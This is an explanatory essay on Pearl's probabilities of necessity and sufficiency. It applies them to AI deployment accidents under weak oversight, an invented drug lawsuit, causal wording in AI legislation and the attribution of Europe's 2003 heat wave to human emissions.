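# Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency as measures of what caused an AI disaster

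## What the measures mean and what they assume

Probabilities of causation are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how far one event was the cause of another. Judea Pearl defined three of them in *Probabilities of causation* in 1999: the probability of necessity (PN), the probability of sufficiency (PS) and the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). Epidemiologists had long used a related measure, the share of a disease that disappears when an exposure is removed. Courts reason in terms of PN when they decide whether a defendant's act caused the damage, and climate scientists have applied the measures to extreme weather. The measures apply just as well to accidents with AI systems, where an inquiry may have to weigh loose supervision, a missing safeguard or a company's decision to release a model.

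A factor can be necessary for a disaster without being sufficient to cause it. Loose supervision of an AI system usually leads to no damage, so it is not sufficient, but it can still be true that tighter supervision would have prevented a particular accident. When asked whether a factor caced a disaster, experts often reply that no single event has a single cause, and that the factor only made such events more likely. Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, consider this reply often too cautious and sometimes wrong. They think it confuses whether the event needed the factor with whether the factor was enough to bring the event about.

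### What "would have been different" means

X is 1 when the factor is present and 0 when it is absent, and Y is 1 when there is harm and 0 when there is none. Every case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the factor and Y(0) without it. If the factor was present and harm followed, then Y(1) = 1, and the dispute is only about Y(0), which nobody observed.

Pearl bases statements about unseen outcomes, which some statisticians have called metaphysical, on a model of how the system works, with one equation for each mechanism. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, text from 2000), Tian and Pearl give the sentence "Y would be y, had X been x" an exact meaning. It means that Y equals y when the equation that normally determines X is replaced with X = x and the model is solved for Y.

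Pearl's example is a garden path. The season influences both the rain and the sprinkler, either of them wets the path, and a wet path is slippery. Someone finds the path slippery and the sprinkler on, and wants to know whether it would be slippery had the sprinkler been off. The first step is to use the evidence to infer whether it rained. In this garden a running sprinkler means a dry season, so it has not rained. The second step is to switch the sprinkler off in the model, leaving the rest of the model alone. The third is to work out the result, which is a dry path. The sprinkler was therefore necessary for the slipperiness. Reaching this answer required knowing the mechanism as well as the facts of the day.

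The same example shows the difference between seeing and doing. The sprinkler being on is evidence about the season if we find it that way, but not if we turn it on ourselves. Pearl writes P(Y = 1 | X = 1) for the probability of Y among cases where X happens to be 1, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) for its probability when someone sets X to 1. Hannart and colleagues use a barometer to show how much the two probabilities can differ, since rain is likely when the needle falls but forcing the needle down does not affect the weather.

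Y(0) also needs a stated alternative, which the mathematics does not supply. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) considers a woman who developed diabetes after taking 80 mg of a cholesterol drug a day for three years. The comparison might be with no drug, with 40 mg, or with two years instead of three, and each requires imagining a different world. We also have to choose what to hold fixed in that world. When American states sued tobacco companies for the extra cost to health services, one could object that people who knew the dangers would have quit, lived longer and perhaps cost more. The suits only make sense if one imagines people with the same lifespans and better health. Dawid and Musio call such choices a matter of imagination rather than science. That seems right, and it means that an inquiry which reports a PN for "weak oversight" has to specify the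 alternative to that oversight.

### The definitions

Let p1 be the probability of the harm with the factor present and p0 its probability with the factor absent. The relative risk is p1 divided by p0. The fraction of attributable risk (FAR) is 1 − p0/p1, the share of the harm's present probability that goes away when the factor is removed. Both come straight from two frequencies. Pearl's three measures are different in kind, because each of them involves an outcome that did not take place:

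- PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Given that the factor was present and the harm occurred, this is the probability that the harm would not have occurred without the factor.
- PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Given that the factor was absent and the harm did not occur, this is the probability that the harm would have occurred with the factor.
- PNS = P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0). This is the probability that the harm occurs with the factor and does not occur without it.

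An action can have a high PN and a low PS. Hannart and colleagues describe a man who fires a gun in a public place that looks empty, and the bullet injures someone standing a kilometre away. Had he not fired, the victim would be unhurt, so PN is close to 1. A shot from that distance hardly ever hits anyone, and a light gust would have made this one miss, so PS is close to 0. A court would very likely still convict him, since blame for what happened depends on PN. PS tends to matter more to a policymaker who wants to know what effect a policy will have.

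PN alone does not distinguish triggers from background conditions. In *Sufficient Causes*, Pearl (2019) revisits the example of a fire that breaks out after someone strikes a match. There would have been no fire without the match and none without oxygen, so PN is 1 for both, but their PS values differ. For the match, PS is roughly the probability that the room contains oxygen, which is nearly 1. For the oxygen, it is roughly the probability that someone strikes a match, which is tiny. Similarly, no inquiry into an AI accident would list the data centre's power supply as a finding, even though its PN is 1 for almost anything a model does there.

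### Ten thousand deployments

In an invented example, companies run 10,000 AI deployments with weak oversight: the system acts on its own and a person reads the logs once a week. Within a year, 300 of them end in serious harm. With strong oversight, where a person approves every consequential action, 100 of the same 10,000 would have done so. The factor is weak oversight, so p1 = 0.03 and p0 = 0.01. The relative risk is 3 and the FAR is 1 − 0.01/0.03 = 0.67.

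To get from there to PN, we have to ask how individual deployments respond. A deployment can be doomed (harm either way), causative (harm only with weak oversight), preventive (harm only with strong oversight) or immune (no harm either way). The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins introduced this scheme in 1986 for people and diseases. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) lists their names for the types.

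Monotonicity is the assumption that the factor, here weak oversight, never prevents a harm that would have occurred without it. No deployment then comes to harm only under strong oversight, so the 100 that would go wrong under strong oversight are doomed to go wrong under weak oversight too. Of the 300 that would go wrong under weak oversight, the other 300 − 100 = 200 go wrong only because oversight is weak. The remaining 9,700 would not go wrong under either.

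The measures follow by counting. Of the 300 deployments that went wrong under weak oversight, 200 would have been fine under strong oversight, so PN = 200/300 = 0.67, the same number as the FAR. Under strong oversight 9,900 deployments stay out of trouble, and 200 of these would come to harm if oversight were weak, so PS = 200/9,900, or about 0.02. PNS is 200/10,000, which is exactly 0.02. In general:

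PN = 1 − p0/p1

PS = (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)

PNS = p1 − p0

An investigator of one of the 300 accidents, knowing nothing else about it, can say that strong oversight would probably have averted it, at odds of two to one. A manager considering relaxing oversight on a deployment that has run safely can say that the deployment will probably come to no harm, at odds of about fifty to one. Both claims are correct, and they concern the same factor and rest on the same data. This is normal for rare harms, because PS cannot be large when p1 is small.

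PN can also be far larger than PS in real data. Pearl uses data on childhood leukaemia in southern Utah and fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada. Among children with high exposure, 30 died of leukaemia and 69,130 survived; among those with low exposure, 16 died and 59,010 survived. Under the assumptions that yield the formulas above, PN is about 0.375 and PS about 0.00016. This means that if a child died after high exposure, the chance that the fallout caused the death was better than one in three. The chance that high exposure would have killed a given healthy child was under two in ten thousand.

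Because the example counts harm "within a year", a deployment that fails in March under weak oversight and would have failed in November under strong oversight counts as harm either way, even though weak oversight brought the failure forward by eight months. Gatto and Campbell show how much timing can matter with an invented twelve-year study of liver cancer. Five of 100 people with a certain gene deletion fall ill, against three of their 100 otherwise identical counterparts. The excess is two cases out of five, or 40 percent. But one of the three counterparts falls ill later than the matching person with the deletion, so the deletion contributed to three of the five cases, or 60 percent. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count a harm that would otherwise have come later as a harm the defendant caused, and equating the attributable fraction with the probability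 of causation in that sense is a common fallacy. Pearl's PN concerns harm by a fixed date, and the choice of date can change its value.

### Where the figure for strong oversight comes from

Nobody can run the same 10,000 deployments both with and without strong oversight, so in practice the figure of 100 comes from other deployments that had strong oversight. This substitution is valid only under exogeneity, which means nothing that affects the harm also influences whether the factor is present. Observed and experimental probabilities are then equal, so P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | do(X = x)) for both values of x. Assigning oversight at random would ensure exogeneity. Climate simulations satisfy it automatically because the modellers set the greenhouse gas levels themselves.

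Companies do not assign oversight at random. Suppose they reserve strong oversight for their most dangerous jobs, and 250 of 10,000 deployments with strong oversight end in harm. The formula now gives 1 − 250/300 = 0.17. The deployments with weak oversight have not changed, so the correct value for them is still 0.67. The formula gives too high a value if careless companies skimp on both oversight and testing, because it then counts harm caused by poor testing as harm caused by weak oversight.

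The formula 1 − p0/p1 can give 1 even when PN is 0. Pearl imagines a firing squad of two perfect marksmen, A and B, who shoot when their captain signals, and the captain signals when the court orders it. In the records, the prisoner dies every time A shoots and never when A holds fire, so 1 − p0/p1 is 1. Yet PN for A's shot is 0, because B's bullet would have killed the prisoner anyway. The formula fails because the captain's signal determines both whether A shoots and whether the prisoner would die without A's shot. PS is 1, because on a day without an order, A's shot alone would have killed the prisoner.

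For this reason Pearl objects to the name "attributable fraction", one of several that epidemiologists give to 1 − p0/p1. On its own, the fraction only compares two frequencies and doesn't show that the factor caused any of the harm. It gives the probability that the factor caused the harm only when exogeneity and monotonicity both hold, and Tian and Pearl complain that writers on attribution rarely state either assumption. They also provide a correction for when exogeneity fails, which requires both trial data and observational records.

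### If weak oversight sometimes prevents harm

Exogeneity can be tested by comparing observed rates with experimental ones. Monotonicity is harder to confirm because it is a claim about every case. Robins and Greenland pointed out that even radiation, which seems purely harmful, might conceivably have helped some of the people exposed to it, since doctors use it to treat cancer.

Strong oversight can do harm. Suppose an agent is halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new server when a reviewer halts it because of an unfamiliar command. The records stay unreadable overnight, and the agent would have finished the move if nobody had been watching.

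Let k be the number of deployments of this sort among the 10,000. The totals have to stay at 300 and 100. Each deployment that comes to harm only with strong oversight uses up one of the 100, so the doomed type shrinks to 100 − k, and the type that comes to harm only with weak oversight grows to 200 + k. Since k can be anything from 0 to 100, the possibilities run between these extremes:

| Response type | k = 0 (monotonicity holds) | k = 100 |
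|---|---|---|
| Harm either way | 100 | 0 |
| Harm only with weak oversight | 200 | 300 |
| Harm only with strong oversight | 0 | 100 |
| No harm either way | 9,700 | 9,600 |
| PN | 0.67 | 1 |
| PS | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| PNS | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Both columns fit the data perfectly. PN is (200 + k)/300, so the figures of 300 and 100 establish only that it lies between 0.67 and 1. Evidence that weak oversight sometimes prevents harm raises PN for the 300 accidents that happened, because fewer of them would have happened anyway. This may be surprising, since one would expect such evidence to count in favour of weak oversight. The evidence leaves the balance of 300 against 100 unchanged, so it does not affect the decision whether to allow weak oversight.

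Tian and Pearl prove the general result. Under exogeneity alone,

max(0, p1 − p0) ≤ PNS ≤ min(p1, 1 − p0).

Dividing all three parts by p1 gives the bounds on PN, and dividing them by 1 − p0 gives the bounds on PS:

max(0, 1 − p0/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

max(0, (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, p1/(1 − p0))

Tightening these bounds requires further assumptions or data. The FAR is still a lower bound on PN whenever the factor raises the risk. A relative risk above 2 therefore guarantees a PN above one half, and courts have used that threshold for "more probable than not". Dawid and Musio stress that a relative risk below 2 does not guarantee a PN below one half. In the Utah data the relative risk is about 1.6, and without monotonicity PN could be anything from 0.375 to 1, so a defendant cannot cite a relative risk below 2 as proof that the fallout probably wasn't the cause.

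The upper bound on PN is below 1 only when p1 and p0 add up to more than 1, which means the harm is common. With p1 = 0.9 and p0 = 0.6, PN lies between 0.33 and 0.44, a usefully narrow range. Disasters are rare, and for rare events the upper bound is always 1.

### Why more data do not settle it

A larger sample would not close the gap in the example. Each deployment runs once, under one kind of oversight. If it goes wrong under weak oversight, the record can't show whether it was doomed either way or went wrong because of the weak oversight. A perfect trial with millions of deployments would estimate p1 and p0 very precisely, but they supply only two equations. Together with the requirement that the shares of the four types add up to 1, that makes three equations for four unknowns, so one number remains undetermined. Dawid and Musio write it as a "slack" quantity, the share of cases whose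 outcome depends on the factor in either direction. In the example it can be anything from 2 to 4 percent. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) reaches the same conclusion for lawsuits over drugs: even the best data on a drug's general effects leave a range for the individual patient.

Pearl gives the example of a bet on a fair coin. One bookmaker pays out if the guess matches the coin. Another ignores the guess and pays out on heads. With either bookmaker, a player wins half the time whatever the guess, so an experiment that varies the guesses and counts the wins can't tell them apart. That requires knowing how each bookmaker decides the payout. A player who wins with the first bookmaker would have lost by guessing otherwise, so the probability of necessity (PN) is 1. With the second, the guess made no difference, so PN is 0.

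Knowing more about the cases helps even when the full mechanism is unknown. Suppose half of the 10,000 deployments write software and half answer customers. Of the 5,000 software deployments, 280 go wrong under weak oversight and 20 would under strong oversight; of the 5,000 customer deployments, 20 go wrong under weak oversight and 80 would under strong. The totals are still 300 and 100, but monotonicity fails because at least 60 of the customer deployments come to harm only under strong oversight. The lower bound on PN also rises to 260/300, or 0.87. PN is at least 0.93 for a software deployment that failed, but could be anywhere from 0 to 1 for a customer deployment that failed. A single PN for "weak oversight" hides this difference, so much of the work in estimating PN is choosing which cases count as similar to the accident.

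Statisticians are still trying to narrow the ranges. *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (Li and Pearl, 2022) extends the bounds to factors and outcomes with more than two levels, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens them using whatever partial causal knowledge is available. Exact values still require further assumptions. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) obtains them by assuming either monotonicity or conditional independence, and acknowledges that both assumptions may fail in practice.

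A milder assumption is that the two potential outcomes are positively dependent, meaning that deployments that would fail under strong oversight are more likely than average to fail under weak oversight. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) reports that positive dependence can tighten the bounds substantially when the outcome is a quantity, such as the size of a loss. The assumption tightens them much less when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no harm. In the example with 300 and 100, it lowers the ceiling on PN from 1 to 0.99.

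## A lawsuit over a death after taking a drug

When a harm is rare, even a perfect trial shows only that PN lies between the FAR and 1. Records of people who chose their own treatment can narrow that range, and Tian and Pearl invented a lawsuit in which such records narrow it to a single number. Mr A took a drug to relieve a symptom of his disease, and died. The manufacturer cites a randomised trial in which the drug barely raised the death rate. The plaintiff replies that the trial covers everybody with the symptom, whereas Mr A chose to take the drug and died while using it. She also produces records of patients who chose for themselves. The manufacturer wants the court to ignore these records, because dying patients may be especially keen on a drug that relieves their symptoms. It also argues that claims about what would have happened are metaphysics.

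The court has these figures for four groups of 1,000 patients:

| | Trial, drug | Trial, no drug | Own choice, drug | Own choice, no drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died | 16 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| Survived | 984 | 986 | 998 | 972 |

The trial and the records together imply that the drug killed Mr A, but the plaintiff would lose on either alone. In the trial p1 is 0.016 and p0 is 0.014, so the FAR is 1 − 0.014/0.016 = 0.125. By that figure, the drug caused one in eight of the deaths among people who took it. The records look even worse for the plaintiff, since patients who chose the drug died at one fourteenth of the rate of those who declined it.

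### Who chose the drug

If the 2,000 patients in the records are a fair sample of the people the trial drew on, 28 of them would have died had none taken the drug, because 14 in 1,000 died without it in the trial. Among the 1,000 who declined the drug, 28 died, which accounts for all the expected deaths. So none of the 1,000 who chose the drug would have died without it. Two of them did die, so PN is 1.

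PS comes from the same kind of counting. In the trial, 16 in 1,000 died with the drug, so 32 of the 2,000 would have died if all of them had taken it. Two of the 32 are the users who did die, which leaves 30 among those who declined. At one extreme, these 30 are the 28 who died anyway plus two of the 972 survivors, so PS is 2/972, or 0.002. At the other, the drug would have saved all 28 and killed 30 of the survivors, so PS is 30/972, or 0.031.

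If the drug never saves anyone, the 2,000 patients divide up like this:

| | Chose the drug | Declined it |
|---|---|---|
| Would die either way | 0 | 28 |
| Would die only with the drug | 2 | 2 |
| Would survive either way | 998 | 970 |

This also explains the 0.125. If everyone took the drug, 32 people would die, and the drug would cause four of those deaths, or one in eight. But the 28 who would die regardless all declined the drug, so their deaths shouldn't count in the case of a man who chose it. In Tian and Pearl's story, terminal patients avoid the drug for unknown reasons.

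The manufacturer was right that the choice was not random, but wrong about the direction of the bias. Suppose all 28 doomed patients had chosen the drug instead, along with two whom it killed. The trial results would be the same, 30 users would have died, and PN would be 2/30, or 0.07. So the trial is compatible with the drug almost certainly not having caused Mr A's death and with it certainly having caused it, depending on how people like him come to take the drug. Randomisation removes that information. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (Shu and Li, 2026) makes the general point that records add nothing to a trial if people's choices have no connection with how they would respond. The records are therefore useful here because of the bias that the manufacturer complained about.

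### The combined bounds

In general, let p1 and p0 come from the trial and the other probabilities from the records, counting users and non-users together. Then

max(0, (P(Y = 1) − p0)/P(X = 1, Y = 1)) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0 − P(X = 0, Y = 0))/P(X = 1, Y = 1))

max(0, (p1 − P(Y = 1))/P(X = 0, Y = 0)) ≤ PS ≤ min(1, (p1 − P(X = 1, Y = 1))/P(X = 0, Y = 0))

These bounds need neither exogeneity nor monotonicity. In the lawsuit, P(Y = 1) is 30/2,000 = 0.015 and P(X = 1, Y = 1) is 2/2,000 = 0.001, so the lower bound on PN is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. Without exogeneity, either data set alone would allow any PN from 0 to 1. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation* that the bounds on PN use the trial's death rate without the drug but not its death rate with the drug. For an AI accident, the experiment would therefore need to test only the safer arrangement, and everything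 else would come from records of actual use.

Under monotonicity the lower bounds become exact values. Tian and Pearl then write PN as the FAR calculated from the records, plus a correction for confounding:

PN = [1 − P(Y = 1 | X = 0)/P(Y = 1 | X = 1)] + [P(Y = 1 | X = 0) − p0]/P(X = 1, Y = 1)

Here the uncorrected part is 1 − 0.028/0.002 = −13, which cannot be a probability. The correction is (0.028 − 0.014)/0.001 = 14, so the sum is 1. People who declined the drug died at a rate only 1.4 percentage points above the trial's rate without it, but even a small bias like this can greatly distort PN, because the formula divides it by the small probability of choosing the drug and dying.

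The two data sets also allow a partial check on monotonicity. If the drug never saves anyone, the death rate among people who chose for themselves whether to take it must lie between the trial's two rates. It does, since 0.015 is between 0.014 and 0.016. This doesn't prove monotonicity, but a rate outside that range would have refuted it or shown that the two studies drew on different populations.

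Tian and Pearl add a Mr B, who has the same disease, has never taken the drug, is still alive and wonders whether to start. The death rate among users was 0.2 percent in the records and 1.6 percent in the trial, but neither study measured the risk for people who, like him, declined the drug and survived. His risk is PS, which is between 0.2 and 3.1 percent. To measure it directly, researchers would have to recruit people like him and give the drug to a random half.

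### Doubling the risk

Civil courts usually find for the plaintiff if it is more probable than not that the defendant's action caused the damage. In *Probability of Causation*, Pearl (2013) asks whether lawmakers had necessary or sufficient causation in mind. The outcome of Mr A's case depends on the answer, since PN is 1 and PS is at most 0.031. Lawyers also ask whether the injury would have occurred "but for" the defendant's action. In *A Note on Causes of Effects*, Pearl takes this phrase to refer to PN, as Greenland and Robins did in 1988. On that reading, the plaintiff needs a PN above one half.

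Courts have often asked instead whether the relative risk exceeds 2, which means the FAR is above 0.5. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative because the FAR is only a lower bound on PN, so some plaintiffs who fail the test should still win. Mr A would fail it because the relative risk in the trial was only 16/14 = 1.14, even though his PN is 1.

The rule is conservative only if there is no confounding, both in the study and in how people like the plaintiff came to take the drug. Suppose a flawless trial finds that 30 in 1,000 patients die with a drug and 10 in 1,000 die without it, a relative risk of 3. Among 2,000 patients, 20 would die regardless and the drug would kill another 40. Now suppose 1,000 of them choose the drug, including all 20 of the first group but only five of the 40. Of the 25 users who die, the drug killed five, so PN is 0.2, but a court that applied the doubling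 rule to the trial's result would find for all 25 families.

Dawid and colleagues trace the difficulty to what the person making the judgment knows. An onlooker who learns that Ann took an aspirin may infer that her headache was bad, and that she was less likely than the people in a trial to recover, with or without the tablet. Ann already knew how bad it was, so she learns nothing new from her own decision. She and the onlooker can reasonably give different probabilities that the aspirin cured her.

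PN is also easy to confuse with statistical significance. The 5 percent significance level is the chance of finding so strong an association if the drug had no effect. It isn't comparable to the 49 percent chance of error that courts appear to tolerate, though according to Barnes (2001), in *Too Many Probabilities*, judges and lawyers new to statistics want to believe that the two figures show science is stricter than law. A study can easily reach significance at the 5 percent level and still give a FAR of 0.1, because a large enough sample makes even a small excess of deaths significant.

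### Chance, and deaths brought forward

Counting patients by type assumes that each patient either would or would not have died without the drug. In 1989 Robins and Greenland considered a model in which death is partly a matter of chance, even given everything about the patient. Suppose a drug raises every patient's risk of death from 1 percent to 2 percent. If each patient's luck would have been the same without the drug, half of those who died on it would have died anyway, and PN is 0.5. If their luck without the drug would have been independent of their luck on it, a patient who died on the drug would have had a 99 percent chance of surviving without it, and PN is 0.99. Both assumptions give the same death rates. Under the second, monotonicity also fails even though the drug raises everyone's risk, because a few patients who survived on the drug would have died without it.

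Tian and Pearl accept that PN depends on the mechanism even without confounding. They treat the probabilities as expressing our ignorance of fixed circumstances. Something about Mr A settled whether he would have lived without the drug, and we don't know what it was. They find this assumption reasonable in medicine and in diagnosing machines, where the relevant characteristics hardly change from one moment to the next. They find it less reasonable in economics, where outside shocks are frequent, and it fails for quantum events, for which Pearl has proposed a separate method. Their defence seems adequate for a drug that acts on a stable disease, but less convincing for language models, which generate text partly at random.

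Robins and Greenland also raised the problem that an exposure can hasten a harm that would have happened anyway. If the 14 in 1,000 who would have died during the trial without the drug all died a month sooner on it, the FAR would still be 0.125, but the drug would have contributed to all 16 deaths. Greenland later called the inference from a doubled risk to the probability of causation "a methodologic error that has become a social problem", in the title of a paper that Dawid and Musio cite. In Pearl's framework, one can reduce the problem by counting deaths up to the day Mr A died instead of the end of the study. Both studies would then have to report when each patient died, and a court would have to decide how much lost time counts as harm. The objection hurts defendants more than plaintiffs, because it makes a low relative risk even weaker evidence of innocence than it appears.

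### From groups to one person

Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2014), in *Fitting Science Into Legal Contexts*, distinguish the effects of causes from the causes of effects. Most science concerns the effects of causes, such as what happens to people who take a drug. Courts want to know the causes of effects, such as what killed this man, and Dawid and colleagues argue that finding them requires its own framework and possibly different data.

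Ann has a headache and is deciding whether to take aspirin. In a large trial, 30 percent of people recover with it and 12 percent without it, and those two numbers are all she needs. Once she has taken it and recovered, she wants to know whether the aspirin caused her recovery, and the trial shows only that the probability of causation is between 0.6 and 1. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* applies the same reasoning to a real drug, which its manufacturer withdrew after serious side effects and which then led to litigation. It warns that counterfactual methods tend to give answers that depend on arbitrary, untestable assumptions.

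Pearl's side answers that potential outcomes are less mysterious than this makes them sound. Once every circumstance apart from the drug is fixed, a patient belongs to one of the four response types, and the unknown joint distribution is just our uncertainty about which. Data can sometimes remove that uncertainty, as the right two data sets do in Mr A's case. Dawid, Faigman and Fienberg (2015), in *On the Causes of Effects*, welcomed Pearl's comments, compared the two approaches in his notation and discussed the practical difficulties of trial courts.

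The two camps largely agree on the mathematics. Dawid and colleagues' 2017 paper adopts Tian and Pearl's combined bounds and shows that records could settle Ann's case too. If 12 percent of the people in the records skipped the aspirin and recovered, they account for the full 12 percent that the trial predicts would recover without it. Aspirin must then have cured everyone who took it and recovered. The two camps still disagree about whether a court will ever have such records for people whose choices resemble the plaintiff's. Dawid and colleagues' argument on this point seems stronger to me, and they end by sympathising with a judge who must rule on the balance of probabilities when the best available answer is "between 0.4 and 0.8".

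They also warn that the probabilities of causation for different causes can add up to more than 1. Ted, for example, smoked for 20 years beside a busy, polluted road and developed lung cancer. His smoking and the pollution may both have been necessary for the cancer. A PN of 0.7 for smoking therefore doesn't imply a PN of 0.3 for the pollution, and a court that wants to divide the damages needs some other rule.

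### Tighter bounds and larger samples

Recent work narrows the ranges, though mostly for PNS. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (Shu, Wang and Li, 2025) gives formulas for causes and outcomes with more than two values. Its hypothetical example compares three treatments for high blood pressure and estimates the share of patients who would do well on one, poorly on another and moderately on the third. With a trial of 900 patients and records of another 900, an earlier method put that share between 0.428 and 0.588. The new formulas put it between 0.509 and 0.588, which shows that such patients are the majority. Shu and Li have since proved that these formulas give the tightest possible ranges for any number of treatments and outcomes, so getting a narrower range from the same kinds of data requires further knowledge.

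Knowing the steps between cause and effect can narrow the bounds. Suppose aspirin works entirely through some change in the body, and researchers know how often aspirin produces that change and how often people recover with and without it. In an example with the same recovery rates as before, Dawid and colleagues show that this information lowers the upper bound for Ann from 1 to 0.76. The lower bound stays at 0.6 because this kind of information never changes it. The information therefore helps a defendant more than a plaintiff, who needs the lower bound to rise. In simulations with one confounder and one intermediate step, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* reports that the average width of the range for PNS fell from 0.28 to 0.23.

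All these bounds assume that we know the underlying probabilities exactly, and in Mr A's case small errors in them would change the result. If 15 of the trial's 1,000 untreated patients had died instead of 14, we would expect 30 deaths without the drug among the 2,000 patients in the records. The people who declined it account for 28, so the two users who died might be the other two who would have died without it, and the lower bound on PN drops from 1 to 0. With 13 deaths, the trial and the records would contradict each other. The lower bound also drops, to 0.46, if 52 percent of patients choose the drug instead of 50 percent and the death rates stay the same. Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers, and that the certainty holds only "barring sample errors".

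Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, calculate how many people such studies need. A study needs at most 1,921 people in the trial and as many in the records to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, compared with 6,147 in earlier work. In their simulations, the average error fell below 0.05 with fewer than 300 people.

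These figures are encouraging for common outcomes but don't apply to rare harms. In Mr A's case PNS lies between 0.002 and 0.016, so a margin of 0.05 is several times wider than the whole range. PN is even harder to estimate. Calculating its bounds involves dividing by the probability of taking the drug and dying, which is 0.001 here, and this multiplies any error in the trial's death rate by 1,000. The trial would need about 21 million people in its untreated group alone to estimate the lower bound on PN to within 0.05.

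### Causal wording in AI law

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* sets out basic questions, including whether causation in law is the same as causation in science. Legislators writing about AI have used several phrases for causation, and PN fits some better than others.

The probability of necessity (PN) fits the EU AI Act best. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or certain other grave harms, such as lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. Suppose a hospital's system ranks a patient as less urgent than she is, a nurse follows the ranking, and she dies waiting. To find PN, we remove the error and work out what would have followed, including what the nurse would have done. We do this however many steps lie between the error and the death, so PN covers indirect causes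 as well as direct ones.

Providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident once they establish a causal link or a "reasonable likelihood" of one. The Act gives no number for that phrase, but it plainly requires less than proof, and a provider whose evidence puts PN between 0.3 and 1 could hardly deny a reasonable likelihood. The alternative still has to be stated, because the patient might have lived if the system had ranked her correctly, but died if the hospital had no system and an overworked nurse had made the same mistake. The same system working properly seems the natural comparison, since the definition refers to a malfunction.

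California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, is harder to match. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. This definition concerns future harm, whereas PN applies to harm that has already happened. A developer assessing the risk in advance would do better to use PNS, the probability that the catastrophe occurs with the model and not without it. PN becomes relevant once such a risk materialises, because developers must also report the resulting harm.

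Even then, a model could contribute to an attack without being necessary for it. If the attacker had another adequate source, PN would be low even if the model gave real help, and whether its contribution was material would remain open (courts have special tests for harms with more than one sufficient cause). PN can also be 1 for a trivial contribution, such as the oxygen in a fire. One of the law's exclusions does follow the logic of PN. It excludes information from a model if people can find it in substantially similar form in a public source other than a foundation model, in which case an attacker would often have managed without the model.

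The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, dealt with proof by splitting the causal chain at the AI system's output. A claimant would have had to show that the defendant was at fault, for example by breaching a duty of care, and that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage. If it was also reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output, the court would have presumed that it had, and the defendant could have tried to rebut this.

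PN could measure both links in that chain and show how much the presumption would have helped claimants. Suppose the probability that the fault was necessary for the output is 0.4, and the probability that the output was necessary for the damage is 0.8. If the two are independent, the probability that both links hold is 0.32. A claimant relying on the ordinary standard would probably lose, but under the presumption, the court would have assumed the weaker link, from fault to output, unless the defendant disproved it.

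The presumption would have mattered most where the evidence leaves a wide range. If the evidence only places the PN for the link from fault to output between 0.4 and 0.8, neither the claimant nor the defendant can show whether it exceeds one half, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. A court can use the bounds to recognize this situation, but only the legislature can decide which side should bear the burden.

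## The European heat wave of 2003

In Mr A's case the court had data from an experimental trial and a set of records. Neither is possible for a heat wave, because there is only one Earth and no part of it can be kept free of added greenhouse gases for comparison. Climate scientists long concluded that they could not attribute any single weather event to human emissions. The UN's climate panel still held this view in its fourth assessment report, IPCC (2007), although it accepted that a change in the probability of such events might be attributable to emissions.

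By then the physicist Myles Allen had asked, in *Liability for climate change* (2003), whether it would ever be possible to sue anyone for damaging the climate. Otto (2017), in *Attribution of Weather and Climate Events*, credits that article with the first method for working out whether, and by how much, an outside influence had changed the likelihood of a particular extreme event. Allen and his collaborators measured the change with the FAR, which they took from epidemiology.

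The summer of 2003 provided a test case within months. It was probably the hottest in Europe since at least 1500. Estimates put excess deaths at up to 35,000 and farm losses at over $10 billion.

### Two sets of simulated summers

Stott, Stone and Allen (2004), in *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, asked how far human activity had raised the risk of such a heat wave. They found it very likely (more than 90 percent confidence) that human activity had at least doubled the risk. They considered it ill-posed to ask whether emissions had caused the heat wave in a simple deterministic sense, because almost any such summer might have occurred by chance in an unaltered climate.

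Both p1 and p0 have to come from simulation. Allen, Pall and colleagues (2007), in *Scientific Challenges in the Attribution of Harm to Human Influence on Climate*, describe how this would work with a perfect climate model. Scientists run the model many times under the conditions of 2003, starting each run from slightly different weather. They start far enough ahead, perhaps a year or two, that the starting weather no longer affects the odds of a hot summer. Then they do the same with the human influence removed. The share of runs with a heat wave is p1 with the human influence and p0 without it. (Investigators of AI incidents can do something similar by replaying a model from a recorded point with one thing changed.)

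The comparison removes only the human influence and keeps everything else as it was in 2003. A volcanic eruption in 2002 could have cooled the summer of 2003, but none occurred, so Allen and colleagues consider that possibility irrelevant. They prefer this comparison to one with the "preindustrial climate" because scientists disagree about what that climate was like and even about which centuries count as preindustrial.

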